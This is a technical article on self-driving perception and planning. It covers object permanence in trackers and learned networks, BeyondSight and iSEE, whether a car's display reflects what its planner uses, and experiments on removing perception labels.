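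A closed-loop test is more informative than these comparisons with recorded drives. On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, adding MomAD to a planner called VAD raised the share of routes completed from 15.0% to 17.4%, or about five more routes. Adding it to SparseDrive raised the share from 16.7% to 18.1%. Smoothness scores also rose. Even with these gains, the cars failed on more than four routes in five, so unsteady planning was only a small part of what went wrong.

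Song and colleagues found that using the last plan worked better than using the last two. *Not All History Helps* (2026) reports that MomAD's plans still drift apart over successive cycles, and argues that a planner should reuse an earlier plan only where it still fits the situation. If a child runs into the road, for example, the plan from half a second ago is the wrong one to follow. The paper's own system separately weights six plans saved half a second earlier, and changes those weights as the car moves through the stages of a manoeuvre.

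## Why a tracked object can vanish: object permanence

When a pedestrian walks behind a van, the next frames show the van but not the pedestrian. A network that blends old frames with new ones gradually replaces her with the van. Object permanence means keeping a previously seen object in the scene representation while the cameras cannot see it.

Papais and colleagues state this as a formal requirement for driving systems. For each object they set o(t) = 1 if at least one lidar or radar return falls on it at time t, and o(t) = 0 if none does. A scene representation R satisfies permanence if the following holds for every object and every time t:

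if o(t) = 0, and o(t′) = 1 at some earlier time t′, then R(t) contains an entry for the object.

Object permanence only requires the system to keep an entry for an object it can no longer see. A system that places a hidden pedestrian ten metres from her true position still meets this requirement, so a test of permanence also has to measure position. The requirement does not cover a child who was already behind the van when the van came into view, because the system has never observed that child. A careful driver slows down anyway, out of general caution rather than because they remember a child.

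### Detection, smoothing and re-identification

Detection identifies objects visible in the current frame. Smoothing makes those detections more stable across several frames, but it also needs fresh measurements, so object permanence matters once the measurements stop.

Object permanence is easy to confuse with re-identification, which means recognising the pedestrian who steps out from behind a van as the one who walked behind it. A system can do that by comparing her clothes and height with stored records, without estimating where she was in between. A system can also keep an entry for her while she is hidden, fail to match it to the person who emerges, and so record two pedestrians. An entry for the hidden pedestrian gives the planner a reason to slow down before she reappears, whereas re-identification can only happen afterwards.

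### Why detections stop

A tracked object can stop producing detections for very different reasons, and the right response depends on which one applies.

| Case | Is the object still nearby? | Can the cameras measure it? | What the scene representation should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian behind a van | Yes | No, the van blocks the view | Keep her, with growing uncertainty about her position |
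| Lead car lost in glare | Yes | Hardly, although nothing blocks the view | Keep it, and treat its distance as out of date |
| Car that has turned off and gone | No | There is nothing to measure | Remove it |

The formal requirement covers the pedestrian but not the lead car, because lidar pulses would still bounce off a car in glare, so the car counts as observable. For a camera-only system, "observable" has to mean that the cameras can measure the object. The requirement then covers the lead car too, which is the most urgent case because it is directly in the path. NHTSA is investigating crashes in which FSD lost a vehicle ahead in poor visibility. Read literally, the formula would also keep a car forever after it has gone, so any working system needs a rule for when to stop tracking an object.

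A tracker that works from a list of detections cannot distinguish these cases, because in each one it receives no detection near the object's predicted position.

### How a standard tracker deletes an object

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Immortal Tracker*, describe the usual cycle, which most trackers of the time ran on every frame:

1. A Kalman filter predicts where each tracked object should be now.
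2. The software pairs new detections with these predictions, choosing the pairing with the greatest total overlap between boxes, and rejects pairs that barely overlap.
3. Each matched track takes in its new detection. An unmatched track moves to its predicted position, which engineers call coasting, and an unmatched detection starts a new track.
4. If a track goes unmatched for several frames, typically fewer than five, the software deletes it.

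The deletion rule works well when misses are rare and unrelated. If a detector misses a visible car in 10% of frames, independently, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. At ten frames a second, a run like that would occur about once every three hours. If glare hides the car in 90% of frames, the probability rises to 0.9⁵, or 0.59, and the first run of five comes after about 0.7 seconds on average.

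In practice, missed detections are not independent, because neighbouring frames share the same glare and blocked view. A detector that loses a car for one second in every ten misses 10% of frames overall, but a tracker that deletes a track after five missed frames in a row will delete it every time.

Wang and colleagues tested an existing tracker on the Waymo Open Dataset, using a lidar detector. It gave vehicles a new identity 2,891 times, and in 2,890 of those cases it had ended the old track too early. Their own tracker never deleted a track, which cut the identity changes to 114.

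This improves re-identification but doesn't solve permanence. The software keeps unmatched tracks internally but outputs only tracks that match a detection in the current frame, so that coasting objects don't count as false positives. It missed 33.4% of vehicles, almost the same as the 33.5% missed by a similar tracker that deletes unmatched tracks after two frames. A planner using this output would receive no track for the pedestrian while she was hidden, though she would be identified as the same person when she stepped out.

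### What coasting gets wrong

Suppose the software does pass coasting tracks to the planner. Coasting usually assumes constant speed, and a hidden object can change speed. If a car brakes at a metres per second squared, its distance from the constant-speed prediction after t seconds is

error = ½ · a · t².

If a hidden lead car brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, while the tracker coasts it at constant speed, its estimated position is 3 metres too far ahead after one second and 12 metres after two. This error is dangerous because it overstates the gap. If a car follows 30 metres behind at a steady speed, the scene representation still shows a 30-metre gap after two seconds, when only 18 metres remain. The error is larger if the lead car was already braking when it vanished, because filter delay makes coasting start from too high a speed.

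The error also prevents the tracker from matching the car to its old track when it comes back into view. Immortal Tracker rejects pairs whose boxes have an IoU below 0.1. For two boxes 4.5 metres long that differ only in position along the road, the IoU falls below that limit when they are about 3.7 metres apart, which this braking car reaches after 1.1 seconds. The returning car then starts a new track while the old one continues along its predicted path. Pedestrians are easier to lose because their boxes are small. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 metres a second and stops behind the van is a full box length from her predicted position in less than half a second.

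Assuming constant speed also works poorly over longer gaps. In *Offline Tracking with Object Permanence*, Liu and Caesar (2023) hid parts of recorded vehicle tracks for between 1.5 and 12.5 seconds and tested how well different methods picked the right continuation from a set of candidates. Choosing the candidate nearest to the constant-speed prediction was right 58.7% of the time. A network that compared the motion before and after the gap and used a map of the lanes was right 90.3% of the time. Because this network runs after the drive has ended and needs data from after the car reappears, it can help engineers produce training labels but cannot warn a moving car about what is currently hidden.

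### Lost objects and ghosts

A longer deletion limit loses fewer objects. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second takes about four seconds to pass behind a six-metre van, but at ten frames a second, a limit of five frames deletes her track after half a second. A five-second limit would keep her track, but it would also keep the track of every car that had turned off the road in the previous five seconds. A track for an object that is no longer there is called a ghost. If a car turns right, coasting moves its ghost straight ahead along the lane, where the planner may brake for it.

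Counting misses makes this trade worse than it has to be, because a miss means different things in different places. Let p be the probability that the detector would find the object if it were where the track puts it. Write the odds that it is there as its probability divided by one minus its probability. If false detections are rare enough to ignore, each miss changes the odds by a simple rule:

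new odds = old odds × (1 − p).

The table starts from a probability of 0.95 that the object is present.

| Situation | p | After 1 miss | After 3 misses | After 5 misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view of the spot | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Glare over the spot | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Spot behind a van | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Three misses in a clear view are nearly conclusive evidence that an object is absent, while five misses in glare are very little evidence. A tracker using this rule would quickly delete the ghost on the open road and keep the pedestrian, at least until the van no longer hid her predicted position and the cameras found nobody there. A fuller version would also lower a hidden object's odds slightly each second to account for the chance that it has driven or walked away.

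The hard part is estimating p, the probability that the system detects an object that is present. For an object behind a van, the software can estimate p fairly well from geometry, because it has the van's position and can calculate which lines of sight the van blocks. For glare, the system needs to detect that its cameras are performing poorly in that part of the image. If it assumes a p of 0.9 when the true value is 0.1, it deletes the car in front after three frames.

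A hidden object's position also becomes less certain over time, and a system can represent this uncertainty instead of simply keeping or deleting the object. A hidden car that might brake at 6 metres per second squared or accelerate at 2 could be anywhere along a 4-metre stretch after one second and a 16-metre stretch after two. *Object Permanence Filter for Robust Tracking with Interactive Robots* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) builds this kind of growing uncertainty into a tracker for robots that work beside people. If an object was moving when it disappeared, the filter extends its motion in a straight line. If it was still, the filter attaches it to the nearest other object, so a ball under a cup moves with the cup. When two objects are equally likely to be hiding it, the filter keeps a copy of it attached to each.

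Once the uncertainty passes a safety threshold, the robot stops, switches to a safe mode or alerts a person. Stopping has little downside for a robot arm, but a car that stops on a motorway because of uncertainty about a hidden vehicle creates a new hazard. The car would have to respond more gradually, for example by widening its following distance as the uncertainty grows.

### Early learned trackers

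Researchers have also tried to teach networks object permanence instead of writing rules for it. *Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov, Li and colleagues, 2021) presented PermaTrack, which detects and tracks objects in ordinary video. Its memory is a grid of learned features carried from frame to frame, and an extra output estimates whether each object is visible or fully hidden.

No large real dataset labelled hidden objects consistently, so Tokmakov and colleagues trained PermaTrack partly on simulated street scenes, where the position of every object is known. The true positions of hidden objects were poor training targets, because the network could not always predict them from earlier frames. In one example, a woman walks behind a bus stop and then stands still. The team therefore replaced the true hidden positions with ones that continued each object's last velocity, starting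 only after the object had been visible for two frames. This in effect taught the network to coast, so like other trackers that coast, it can misplace a hidden object that brakes. At test time, PermaTrack used its boxes for hidden objects to recover their identities but reported only the visible ones, since the benchmarks had no labels for the rest.

One method that requires no retraining feeds a detector its own recent output. Many detectors first propose regions of the image that may contain an object and then examine each one. *Object Permanence in Object Detection Leveraging Temporal Priors at Inference Time* (Fürst, Bhugra and colleagues, 2022) adds the previous frame's detections to these proposals. In the paper's example, the modified detector finds a person who stays largely hidden behind a street light for 30 frames, while the ordinary detector misses him.

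Across eleven pedestrian videos, the best version raised mAP by an average of 10.3 points, from 53.8, but lowered it by 3.1 points on one video. A simpler version gained 7.3 points and never scored lower than the original. Both versions still score each proposal against the current image, so they need some trace of the object in it. The method therefore suits a car that is faint in glare better than a pedestrian who is completely out of sight, although the test videos were mostly chosen for crowds, not glare.

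### Why learned systems forget

Training on public driving data encourages networks to drop hidden objects. The standard practice on nuScenes, in both training and scoring, is to discard every labelled box that contains no lidar or radar return. When the van hides the pedestrian from these sensors, her label therefore disappears too. A network that still reports her is penalized for a false positive, while one that drops her is not. Liu and Caesar noticed the same effect in tracking, where the official scoring can count a correctly recovered hidden vehicle as an error. Camera-only networks also learn to drop hidden objects, although they never receive the lidar data.

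A tracked object can also vanish because the network's memory is too short. A network that takes in a fixed stack of frames covering the last two seconds has no image of a pedestrian who has been out of sight for three seconds. Query-based systems can keep track of an object for longer, but they commonly lower the confidence of old queries with every frame, so an unseen object gradually disappears.

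Even a network with plenty of memory may not use it. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested V-JEPA 2, a general video model from Meta that learns by predicting the missing parts of clips. Its encoder turns video into features, and its predictor fills in features for hidden regions. The researchers hid a moving ball and checked whether the predictor's output for the hidden region was closer to a scene that still contained the ball or to the same scene without it.

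At the moment the ball was hidden, ViT-H, one of the three versions tested, was closer to the scene with the ball in 92% of cases. About a quarter of a second later, this had fallen to 0%. ViT-H kept a stationary ball in 41% of cases on average, and the other two versions did worse.

After a box closed over the ball, a simple readout of the encoder's features could still identify what was inside for the following 3.5 seconds. The same readout found the ball in the predictor's output in only 2% of scenes half a second after the box closed, and in none after that. Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor for 3,000 steps on simulated scenes with containers, and the share of cases in which it predicted the ball rose from 5% to 100%.

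What a network learns about hidden objects also depends on its training examples. Training on real video, with regions hidden until the end of each clip, taught the predictor to keep track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 seconds. After that, it mostly placed the ball where it was last visible. On a road, the same error would place an overtaking car beside a lorry it had already passed.

The experiment used simple rendered scenes and a model that does not drive, so the timings are weak evidence about any car. The results do weaken the common assumption that a large enough video network will learn object permanence by itself. V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% on a standard test of intuitive physics and still lost track of the ball. Tesla's network may well do better, since the company chooses its own training data and can label hidden objects. According to Elluswamy, that network plans without an explicit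 list of objects, so no miss counter deletes a track. Only a probe of this kind, or a driving test built around hidden people, would show whether its features still represent the pedestrian behind the van.

### BeyondSight

BeyondSight, the system that Papais and colleagues built on SparseDrive, addresses both the labels and the memory. Its input is camera images, and it represents each road user as a query. Each frame passes through three stages, shown here for the pedestrian behind the van:

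1. The temporal prior decoder takes her query from the previous frame and moves it forward according to her motion. It has no access to the new images, so an image of the van cannot overwrite her.
2. The observation decoder looks for objects in the new images, starting from the moved queries and some fresh ones. Training penalises this stage only for visible objects, so it does not have to invent a person it cannot see.
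3. The posterior fusion decoder compares the two versions of each object, keeps the one with the higher confidence and refines it. It also estimates whether the object is currently observable.

While she is hidden, the observation decoder produces no convincing detection, so the network keeps the moved query. The resulting list goes to the same prediction and planning stages that SparseDrive uses. The additions make the network less than 5% larger and slow it from 6.1 to 6.0 frames a second.

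For training, Papais and colleagues extended the nuScenes labels into a dataset called nuScenes-Permanence. By their analysis, about 30% of road users in nuScenes are unobservable at any one moment, either because they are out of sensor range or because something blocks the view. The extension raises the number of boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. They describe this as 30% growth, but the new boxes make up 30% of the extended set, which is growth of about 42% over the original.

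| Type of box | Number | Share of the extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 932,000 | 70% |
| Existing boxes without sensor returns, previously discarded | 266,000 | 20% |
| Positions filled in between two sightings | 11,000 | 1% |
| Positions extended beyond the last sighting | 119,000 | 9% |

Two-thirds of the new boxes were therefore already in nuScenes, but standard practice had been to discard them. Software estimated the others. Papais and colleagues checked its accuracy by hiding stretches of known tracks and having the software reconstruct them. The average error was 0.14 metres for gaps of up to two seconds and 1.11 metres for gaps of four to six. Both the method and the benchmark assume fairly smooth motion and exclude sudden hidden stops and turns, including the case coasting handles worst, a car that brakes hard while out of sight.

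The experiments separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the design. Hidden mAP covers only unobservable objects, and planning error is the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

| System | Training labels | Visible mAP | Hidden mAP | Planning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive | Standard | 0.415 | 0 | 0.61 |
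| With temporal prior and fusion | Standard | 0.413 | 0 | 0.61 |
| SparseDrive | Extended | 0.403 | 0.021 | 0.61 |
| With temporal prior | Extended | 0.406 | 0.126 | 0.58 |
| Full BeyondSight | Extended | 0.421 | 0.249 | 0.54 |

The new stages help only when the network is also trained on labels for hidden objects, and those labels achieve almost nothing on their own. This is the clearest evidence available that these networks forget objects because of how people build and train them, not because of any limit of cameras.

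A hidden mAP of 0.249 is hard to compare with the visible score because the benchmark allows larger position errors the longer an object has been out of sight. This is reasonable for scoring a guess, but for a car last seen at 36 kilometres an hour and hidden for two seconds, the allowance grows by about four metres, the width of a lane.

Performance falls, and ghosts multiply, as objects stay hidden for longer.

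| Time hidden | Hidden mAP | Hidden objects kept | Hidden predictions that match no hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 s | 0.307 | 62% | 85% |
| 2–4 s | 0.230 | 53% | 89% |
| 4–6 s | 0.219 | 35% | 98% |

The last row has about 49 wrong predictions for every correct one. Many of the wrong ones probably have low confidence, which would explain why they barely affect mAP, since false detections ranked near the bottom by confidence lower it only slightly. In a car, a high confidence threshold would remove most of the false detections but also some real pedestrians, and Papais and colleagues do not report how a planner would perform at each threshold. They acknowledge that old entries can drift or persist after an object has gone, particularly when it has been hidden for more than six seconds.

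### What the planning scores can show

The fall in planning error from 0.61 to 0.54 metres is an open-loop result, meaning that the car never acts on its plan. The plan is compared with the path a human driver took, so a planner can score worse for slowing down near a hidden pedestrian. Suppose the human driver passed the van at 40 kilometres an hour and nobody stepped out. A planner that immediately slowed to 25 because it remembered the pedestrian would be about 12 metres behind the driver's recorded position after three seconds, and would score far worse than one that had forgotten her. Open-loop scores on nuScenes also barely change when researchers blank the cameras, so the seven-centimetre gain is weak evidence of safer driving.

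Papais and colleagues also tested 600 samples in which a hidden road user's future path came within 12 metres of the car's plan. The collision rate there fell from 0.163 to 0.08. If these are percentages, like the other collision rates in the paper, that is a drop from about one colliding sample in 600 to half a sample, averaged over the planning period. One of their examples is more informative than this average. SparseDrive drops a vehicle hidden behind another and plans a path across its future route, while BeyondSight leaves room for it. The case for object permanence in driving still needs a closed-loop test, in which the hidden pedestrian steps out and the car has to stop.

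BeyondSight also does not test the case of a lead car in glare. It labels a car observable whenever lidar reaches it, so the observation decoder is trained to detect that car in the image even if glare hides it. The temporal prior does not use the image and could in principle keep track of the car through the glare, but only if the fusion stage gives it more weight than a confident but wrong prediction from the washed-out image.

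### iSEE

A system that could tell when it had stopped seeing an object would not have to count misses. *iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) presents a network that learns to do this without labels. The network divides each frame into small patches and represents the scene as a fixed number of slots, each a list of numbers that attaches to one object. In ordinary slot models, every slot updates on every frame, so a hidden car's slot soon attaches to whatever is in front of the car.

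iSEE measures how strongly the image patches in each frame match a slot and divides this by the highest value the slot has had so far. When the result near the object's last position drops below 0.5, the network treats the object as hidden and freezes the part of the slot that describes its appearance. Its position keeps changing, estimated by a small add-on network called the walker. When the match anywhere in the image rises above 0.9, the slot resumes normal updates. The gap between the two thresholds stops a brief glimpse from ending the hold. The walker learns only from where objects reappear, so nobody has to label their hidden positions.

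The main tests used LA-CATER, a set of computer-generated scenes in which objects pass behind one another and cones cover a target and sometimes carry it away. The table shows the percentage of times an object returned to its original slot or track. SlotContrast is the model that iSEE extends. RAM is a 2022 successor to PermaTrack, trained on labelled boxes, identities and visibility. KITTI contains footage of real cars.

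| Method | Static camera, hidden 0.2–1 s | Static camera, over 4.2 s | Moving camera, 0.2–1 s | Moving camera, over 4.2 s | KITTI, up to 2.2 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 63.4 | 23.9 | 30.2 | 13.7 | 29.0 |
| iSEE | 95.1 | 77.5 | 82.0 | 64.2 | 48.4 |
| RAM | 90.2 | 88.7 | 95.0 | 69.5 | 87.1 |

Recovering 77.5% of objects after more than four seconds, or 64.2% with a moving camera, is a large improvement for a method without labels, but these scores measure re-identification. Paudel and colleagues measured permanence separately, as the share of hidden frames in which the predicted box roughly overlapped the true one. For objects behind others, iSEE scored 80.5 with a static camera and 54.4 with a moving one. Leaving the object at its last position in the image scored 51.4 with a moving camera. A car's cameras are nearly always moving, so the moving-camera comparison is the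 relevant one, and in that setting iSEE adds little for a plainly blocked object. It helps much more when a cone carries the target away, where iSEE scored 46.3 and the fixed position 13.6.

There is little evidence from real roads. In KITTI, Paudel and colleagues found only 39 suitable cases of a car disappearing and reappearing, involving 29 cars. The reported percentages fit 15 recoveries out of 31 for iSEE and 9 out of 31 for SlotContrast, a difference of about six cases. The test used a small crop of the image around each car. Because there were so few real cases, they trained the walker for KITTI on artificial ones, replacing a visible car's features with features from elsewhere in the image.

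It fails in several ways. A slot sometimes attaches to a similar-looking object, which on a road could mean mistaking one grey saloon for another, or resumes updating while the target is still hidden. If the slot was on the wrong object before the target was hidden, nothing later corrects it. The predicted position can move in the wrong direction, move while the object is still, or stay still while the object moves. Sometimes the predicted box is too small to count as a match. If the prediction stayed still, it would leave the pedestrian behind the middle of the van while she walked to its front edge, where the planner most needs to account for her.

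## Whether the screen shows what the planner uses

A driver sees only the dashboard visualisation, a drawing of surrounding vehicles, people and lanes. The driver cannot see the network's position estimates jitter or its record of a hidden pedestrian fade. When a parked car jumps sideways in the drawing, the planner may have received the same jump, a smaller one or none, depending on how engineers connected the planner and the drawing to the rest of the network.

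### Features, outputs, drawing and plan

Suppose a delivery van is parked 40 metres ahead. The network represents it internally with features, a large set of learned numbers that no person can interpret directly. A head decodes them as a van 40.3 metres ahead and 5.9 metres long, with a score of 0.71. Rendering software then places a three-dimensional model of a van on the screen. The plan is a path and a speed, such as passing the van with 1.2 metres to spare at 30 kilometres an hour.

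People call all four of these "what the car sees", but they can differ. The features may contain evidence that the van's door is opening, but the box has no field for that. If the drawing leaves out the score, a van scored 0.51 looks as certain as one scored 0.99. The plan may not depend on the box at all.

### Four ways to connect the planner

In an object-list design, the classic modular system, the planner receives the decoded boxes and little else. If the software draws those same boxes, the screen is a good guide to the planner's input. When a van's position jumps three metres in the list, the planner receives that jump too.

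A shared-query design passes object queries to later stages instead of boxes. The best-known example is UniAD, which *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a chain of detection, tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy prediction in one network built around planning. A head decodes each query into a box, while later stages use the queries directly. A disturbed query can therefore change both the box and the plan, but an error in the head affects only the box.

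*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes VeteranAD, whose planner takes in both features for each surrounding vehicle and distances calculated from boxes. A head decodes the boxes from the same features, and the software measures the distance from each box to points along the candidate paths. A three-metre error in a box can therefore change one of the planner's inputs by up to three metres, while the features stay the same.

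In a parallel design such as PARA-Drive, the heads and the planner take the same bird's-eye-view features, but the planner receives nothing from the heads. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) builds on PARA-Drive partly because its planner works independently of the auxiliary tasks. Switching off the box head in a moving car would not change the plan. The head does affect the planner during training, when its errors help shape the features the planner learns from.

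GGDriver has a label-free design. Sun and colleagues train it on recorded human paths and on scores for its candidate paths, without boxes or maps. Object labels still have some indirect influence, because on one benchmark the scores come from the benchmark's own code, which has to know where other vehicles were to count collisions. A car with such a planner could still display many objects on its screen, but the drawing would have to come from a separate network or from a probe, a small readout that engineers train on the finished features. A successful probe shows that the features contain the van's position, but not that the planner uses it.

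| Design | What the planner receives | Source of a drawn box | Effect on the plan if only the box is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object list | Boxes | The same boxes | Plan can change |
| Shared queries | Object queries | A head on the same queries | None |
| Parallel | Shared features | A head on the same features | None |
| Label-free | Image features | A separate network or a probe | None |

In a toy version of the parallel design, the screen and the plan can change independently. The shared features hold just two numbers, a and b, both normally zero. The box head computes the van's distance as 40 + 10a metres, and the planner computes braking as 3b metres per second squared. If noise raises a to 0.3, the van jumps three metres on the screen but the car doesn't brake, whereas noise that raises b to 1 makes the car brake firmly with no change on the screen. In a real network, the box head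 and the planner each use thousands of numbers, many of them shared, and nobody can tell how many by watching the screen.

A driving score does not show which design a car uses. The NAVSIM benchmark scores planned paths in recorded real scenes for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. In VeteranAD's results table, UniAD scores 83.4 out of 100 and PARA-Drive 84.0, both with cameras alone, while VeteranAD scores 90.2. Sun and colleagues report 94.2 for GGDriver. These systems differ in much more than how their parts are connected, so the scores can't be used to rank the designs, but they do show that a planner can score well without producing boxes.

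### From a jumping car on the screen to a jumping car in the planner

People often reason about a restless display as follows:

1. The screen shows a car jumping.
2. The screen shows what the system perceives.
3. The planner acts on what the system perceives.
4. So the planner is dealing with a jumping car.

A passenger filming the screen with a phone can confirm that a drawn car jumped, but the cause may not be the software's estimate of that car's position. The screen shows positions relative to the driver's own vehicle, so if the software's estimate of its own heading wobbles by one degree, an object 60 metres ahead appears to move sideways by about a metre, as does everything else at that distance. A jump that affects one car is therefore better evidence of an error in tracking that car than a jump that affects the whole street.

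The claim that the screen shows what the system perceives is much weaker, because rendering software makes its own changes. It may use a higher confidence cutoff than the rest of the system, so that an object scoring 0.4 never appears. It may also lag. At 50 kilometres an hour, a 0.2-second delay makes a parked car ahead appear 2.8 metres further away than it is. The software may even get the boxes it draws from a network that is not otherwise used for driving.

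Drawing vehicles as stock models adds further errors. Suppose the software draws a car as 4.5 metres long and a lorry as 16 metres long, and centres each on the estimated position. With the centre 50 metres ahead, the back of the car is at 47.75 metres and the back of the lorry at 42. If the network's classification changes from car to lorry, the rear bumper on the screen jumps almost six metres towards the driver, although the estimated centre has not moved.

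Tesla owners have seen many objects drawn as the wrong model. Tesla Oracle's *Tesla Vision renders cargo train bogies as semi-trucks on the center display* describes a video in which a car waiting for a goods train drew the train as a series of lorries. The enthusiast site Not a Tesla App, in *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, notes that the software has drawn construction barrels as traffic cones. Neither drawing shows that the planner mistook the train for traffic or the barrel for a cone, because the screen can draw only the models it has, and a planner that works from features isn't limited to them.

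The third step is that the planner acts on what the system perceives. This is true in some sense of nearly every design, but "what the system perceives" means something different here than in the second step. In the second step it has to mean the decoded boxes, since those are what rendering software can draw. In the third it means queries or features, unless the planner uses an object list. The argument works for a car that draws the raw boxes from the same list its planner uses. For any other car, someone has to show that the disturbance in the box was already present in the planner's own input.

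### Why "it's only the display" does not follow either

No planner takes the on-screen drawing as input, but display glitches can still accompany planning errors because both can have the same cause. Glare that makes a drawn car flicker has also reached the features the planner uses. Even if a separate network produced the display, it would receive the same washed-out images.

Suppose, as a rough example with invented numbers, that the features are seriously wrong in 2% of frames. Drawn objects flicker in 60% of those frames and, because of faults in the head or the rendering, in 3% of the rest. Flicker then appears in about 4.1% of all frames, and the features are seriously wrong in 29% of those. Most flickers would be harmless, but a serious fault would be more than fourteen times as likely in a frame with flicker as in an average frame. Calling flicker either harmless or dangerous requires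 real values for these rates.

A steady display doesn't prove that perception is working properly either. If the rendering software moves each object only a fifth of the way to its new position in each frame, a three-metre error lasting one frame appears as a 60-centimetre jump that soon fades. A planner that uses the unsmoothed object list would receive the full three-metre error.

### A ghost without braking, and braking without a ghost

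Suppose the screen shows a pedestrian in a lane that is actually empty, and the car drives straight on. The box head may have made an error that never reached the planner. The display may have kept an old track after the rest of the system dropped it. Or the planner may have received the false pedestrian and correctly given it little weight. Drivers tend to find this reassuring, because the car seems to have used better information than the screen showed.

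A test by the robotaxi company Motional shows how a safety driver can misread why a car stops. Kenny (2024) describes CW-Net, a module that researchers at MIT and Motional attached to a trained planner. It translates the planner's internal state into concepts such as "close to cyclist" and makes the last part of the planner use those concepts to choose a path. On a private track, the test car stopped every time it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed it was reacting to the cyclist. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (2026), the planning model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist and chose a path that would have caused a collision. The car stopped only because its emergency braking intervened at close range.

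If a separate display network had drawn that cyclist, the screen would have looked the same as it does with the ghost, with an object in the path and a plan that doesn't account for it. The driver would have to look through the windscreen to tell which one was real. Motional's car uses lidar as well as cameras, and MIT News attributes the failure to how the model was configured.

If the car brakes hard while the screen shows an empty road, the screen may have left out an object because it scored below the display's cutoff or because the software has no model for it. The car may also have responded to something other than an object, such as a speed limit, a navigation instruction or a blind corner where human drivers slow down. Or the planner may have reacted to something that was not there.

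Motional reports that one of its test cars repeatedly stopped near a traffic cone, which the operator took to be the cause. The car still stopped after researchers removed the cone. CW-Net indicated that the experimental planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. A dashboard that accurately showed the cone would have strengthened the operator's mistaken explanation.

### How to test whether a planner uses an output

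Removing the cone tested whether it was a cause. Engineers with access to the software can run more precise tests of this kind, starting by listing every input the planner receives while the car is driving. If the decoded boxes are not on the list, a wrong box cannot have caused a wrong plan. If they are, a wrong box still may not be the cause, because the trained planner may barely use them.

The next step is to replay a recorded drive, delete one object from the decoded list and compare the new plan with the old one. Several details decide whether the comparison means anything:

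- The object has to matter. Deleting a car parked behind the vehicle would leave most plans unchanged in any design.
- The deletion has to cover enough earlier frames to clear the planner's memory of the object.
- Some planners start from random noise and produce a different path on every run, so engineers have to reuse the same noise or compare many runs.
- A planner may receive the same information twice. VeteranAD's planner also attends directly to image features, so it could still avoid a van whose box had gone.

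In a parallel design, deleting a box doesn't change the plan, whether or not the planner responds to the van. To find out whether the planner responds, engineers have to remove the van further upstream, from the features or the images.

Tesla appears to have a tool for this. In his 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy showed a network that generates video from all eight cameras and can alter a recorded scene. In one example, a car that had stayed in its lane now cut across the Tesla's path while the other vehicles moved as before. Removing a car should be no harder than redirecting one. But in a February 2026 talk, Elluswamy replayed an old incident involving a pedestrian with a dog, and the generated version lacked the stop sign from the original. He called the sign unimportant there. In a deletion test, an accidental change like that could alter the plan,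 and the difference could be wrongly attributed to removing the car.

Engineers can also remove the head that produces boxes, retrain the network and compare how well it drives. This measures whether learning to produce boxes helped the planner learn, not whether the planner uses the boxes on the road. A parallel planner may gain a lot from that training even if it never receives the boxes as input.

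### What happens when researchers remove the perception labels

In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining test on TransFuser, a planner that normally also learns to label a map of the ground and detect nearby vehicles. They tested its camera-only form with a later, harder version of the NAVSIM score, on which human drivers reach 97.9.

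They combined this with a training method called ViRA, which pushes the planner's features to resemble those of a large vision network that other researchers had already trained on general images or 3D scenes. The researchers tried five such networks, none of which is needed in the car.

| Training of TransFuser | With perception labels | Without perception labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83.6 | 82.6 |
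| ViRA, least helpful of five networks | 88.8 | 86.4 |
| ViRA, most helpful of five networks | 89.3 | 89.1 |

Perception labels raised the planner's score by one point in ordinary training. The gain was 0.2 points with the best vision network and 2.4 with the weakest, so the labels helped mainly when the source of visual knowledge was poor. A second planner, DiffusionDrive, scored between 91.3 and 91.9 when trained with labels and ViRA, and 92.3 with ViRA and no labels.

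In another experiment, more relevant to the screen, they repeated ViRA with an untrained vision network, whose features are essentially random, and measured both the decoded map and the plan. Map quality is the percentage overlap between predicted and true areas.

| TransFuser, with perception labels | Overlap for vehicles | Overlap, all classes | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 27.1 | 36.4 | 83.6 |
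| ViRA with an untrained network | 14.7 | 30.7 | 82.0 |
| ViRA with a trained network | 33.4 | 39.1 | 89.0 |

With the untrained network, the overlap for vehicles fell by almost half, and a screen drawn from that map would have looked far worse, but the planning score dropped by only 1.6 points. With the trained network, the map improved moderately and the planning score rose by 5.4 points. Map quality and planning score moved in the same direction both times, which is evidence against treating display errors as irrelevant, but the sizes of their changes did not closely track each other. NAVSIM's average could also hide a few scenes in which the missing vehicles mattered a great deal, and the other cars in its recorded scenes do not react to the plan.

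Holtz and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, tested the link between perception and the planner in closed loop on the simulated Bench2Drive routes. Their system, BevAD, has one auxiliary head, for object detection. They dropped the other tasks that UniAD and PARA-Drive use because these brought no demonstrable gain in closed-loop driving in initial tests and slowed the system.

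They then varied how much of the 100-by-100 bird's-eye-view grid the planner received. They hid the outer fifth on each side and merged the remaining squares into larger patches.

| What the planner received | Number of patches | Success rate | Average path error against recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole grid | 10,000 | 36.4% | 1.45 m |
| Edges hidden during driving only | 6,000 | 41.4% | 1.45 m |
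| Edges hidden in training as well | 6,000 | 42.0% | 1.53 m |
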